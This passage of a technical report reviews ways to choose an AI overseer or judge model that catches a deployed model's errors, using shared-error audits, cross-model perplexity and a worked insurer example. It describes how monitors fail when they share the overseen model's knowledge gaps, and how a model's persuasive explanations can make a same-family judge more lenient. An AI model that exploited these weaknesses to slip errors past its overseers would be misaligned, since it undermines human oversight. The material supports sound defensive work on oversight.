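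Reading both models' activations scored about 0.01 lower than reading the better model's alone. It did beat reading the weaker model's alone, though, and a developer without labels may not know which model is better. Logistic probes trained to tell true claims from false ones did best, with an AUC of 0.90. Shared errors don't seem to produce a distinctive joint pattern in the two models' activations, and the most effective way to find them was to tell true claims from false ones more accurately.

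### Auditing dependence where answers are known

A developer could also measure shared errors on questions with known answers and use the result to choose overseers for other work. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models from six families.

Their first measure looks for pairs of models that fail together more often than the difficulty of the questions would predict. For each question, they calculate d, the share of the other 16 models that fail. They then estimate how likely each model in the pair is to fail a question of that difficulty, pᵢ and pⱼ. The question's contribution to the score is:

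(1 − d) × (B − pᵢpⱼ)

Here B is 1 if both models fail a question and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average over all questions. A joint failure adds far more to the score on an easy question than on a hard one. Suppose 10% of the other models fail a question, and each model in the pair has a 10% chance of failing it. If both fail, the question contributes 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. If all three figures are 90%, a joint failure contributes only 0.1 × 0.19, or about 0.02.

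The other measure uses only the questions that both models get wrong. It shows how much more often they choose the same wrong option than that option's popularity among other models would predict.

The researchers calculated both scores from biology and psychology questions, then had three judges mark answers in law and business. Judges that shared more errors with a model tended to be less reliable when they approved its answers, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.52. The same scores gave correlations of 0.44 and 0.46 on competition mathematics. This suggests that an audit in one subject can provide some information about another.

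Some of the correlation could arise because weak models give more wrong answers, which makes a judge's approvals less reliable for them even if it treats every model alike. The mathematics result for joint failures also depends on the extra weight given to easy questions. Without that weight, the correlation is 0.03.

Accounting for the dependence between the three judges made little difference to the accuracy of their combined vote. A simple majority vote was 84.7% accurate, weighting judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and also giving dependent judges less weight raised it to 88.2%.

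### Surprise at another model's answer

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, offer a check for individual answers that needs no labels. A second model, the verifier, reads the first model's answer, and the researchers record the probability p that it assigned to each of the answer's T tokens. Its surprise, or cross-model perplexity, is:

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p)

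If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the surprise is 10. If both probabilities are 0.8, the surprise is 1.25. In one example, Llama wrongly answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen verifier gave "1942" a low probability. The signal can expose an error even when the first model is confident in its answer.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, surprise detected wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On grade-school mathematics, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58. Having the verifier solve the mathematics problems itself and comparing the answers raised the AUC to 0.90 but required more computation.

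The signal fails when the verifier has the same knowledge gaps as the model it checks. When Qwen checked Mistral's answers to trivia questions, the AUC was 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUC of 0.85. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Gorbett and Jana suggest that representational similarity might help in choosing a verifier, but they leave that to future work.

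### A selection procedure

None of these methods replaces labels, so a developer should label at least some data before choosing an overseer. Gorbett and colleagues recommend labeled tests and would add the floor to them as a minimum for shared errors. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) puts several label-free checks before expert review but warns that passing them doesn't show a judge is accurate.

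The procedure below combines these ideas. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence against simply choosing the most accurate model.

| Step | What evidence supports | What is a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test accuracy on labeled items like those in deployment | Accuracy strongly affects missed errors, and results from other data can mislead | How many items to label |
| 2. Count the errors shared with the overseen model | Shared errors vary widely between pairs, and family is a poor guide to them | How large a difference matters |
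| 3. Compute the floor on unlabeled items | The floor is a proven minimum if the pairs are true opposites | Treating a rise in the floor as a warning |
| 4. Check for leniency | Some judges favor their own family's text | The particular test used here |
| 5. Weigh cost and access | Nothing general | The whole step |

In this invented example, an insurer uses a model, M, to answer customers' questions about its policies. Of the three candidate overseers, A is from M's family, B is a strong model from another company, and C is a small open model from a third family. Experts write 2,500 true claims about the policies and a false opposite for each. M accepts 250 of the false claims. The insurer sets each candidate's cutoff so that the candidate rejects 5% of the true claims.

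| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted, out of 2,500 | 125 | 150 | 300 |
| Error correlation with M | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| M's errors missed, out of 250 | 85 | 65 | 80 |
| Pairs certified by the floor, out of 2,500 labeled | 17 | 13 | 40 |
| Pairs certified by the floor, out of 2,500 new and unlabeled | 18 | 15 | 42 |
| M's errors missed when M explains its answer, out of 250 | 105 | 70 | 84 |

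A is the most accurate. If the insurer could afford fewer labels, *Metric Match* (2026) describes a way to choose which items experts should label. Compared with random selection, this method reduced the error in estimates of a judge's reliability by 18.7% on average. A stronger model's verdicts would be a risky substitute for expert labels, because Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in an answer key looks exactly like an error shared by every judge.

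B misses the fewest of M's errors, although A is more accurate and C's errors are less correlated with M's. Choosing by accuracy or error correlation alone would have picked the wrong candidate. B's lead over C is uncertain, though, because if they disagree on 75 of M's errors, a gap of 15 or more in the number missed would arise by chance about one time in ten.

The insurer generates another 2,500 pairs from new policies that no expert has reviewed. The floor barely changes for any candidate, so there is no sign that the labeled test is out of date. If B's count had jumped from 13 to 60, the insurer would have needed to label some of the new claims before relying on B. The insurer should not rank the candidates by the floor, because C has the highest floor but misses fewer of M's errors than A.

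**Leniency.** Each candidate now judges the same 250 errors in a new conversation, with M's written explanation attached and the candidate's cutoff reset to keep false alarms at 5%. A misses 20 more errors than before, B five more and C four more. The claims haven't changed, so gaps in knowledge alone can't explain A's larger increase. M's familiar style or persuasive reasoning may be influencing A's judgments. Either way, A is a worse overseer than the accuracy test suggested.

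If M gives customers 1,000 wrong answers a month, B would miss about 280 and C about 336. If B costs $2,000 a month more to run than C, the insurer pays about $36 for each additional error B catches, which is cheap if a wrong answer can lead to a rejected claim or a lawsuit. If privacy rules prevent the insurer from sending customers' questions to another company, it should run C on its own hardware.

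The insurer could also use more than one overseer, in which case it shouldn't discard a candidate just for being less accurate. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), panels that kept all their judges and calibrated the combined verdict on labeled data did better than panels of only the most accurate judges. C might then be worth adding to B if C catches errors that B misses and the extra false alarms are manageable.
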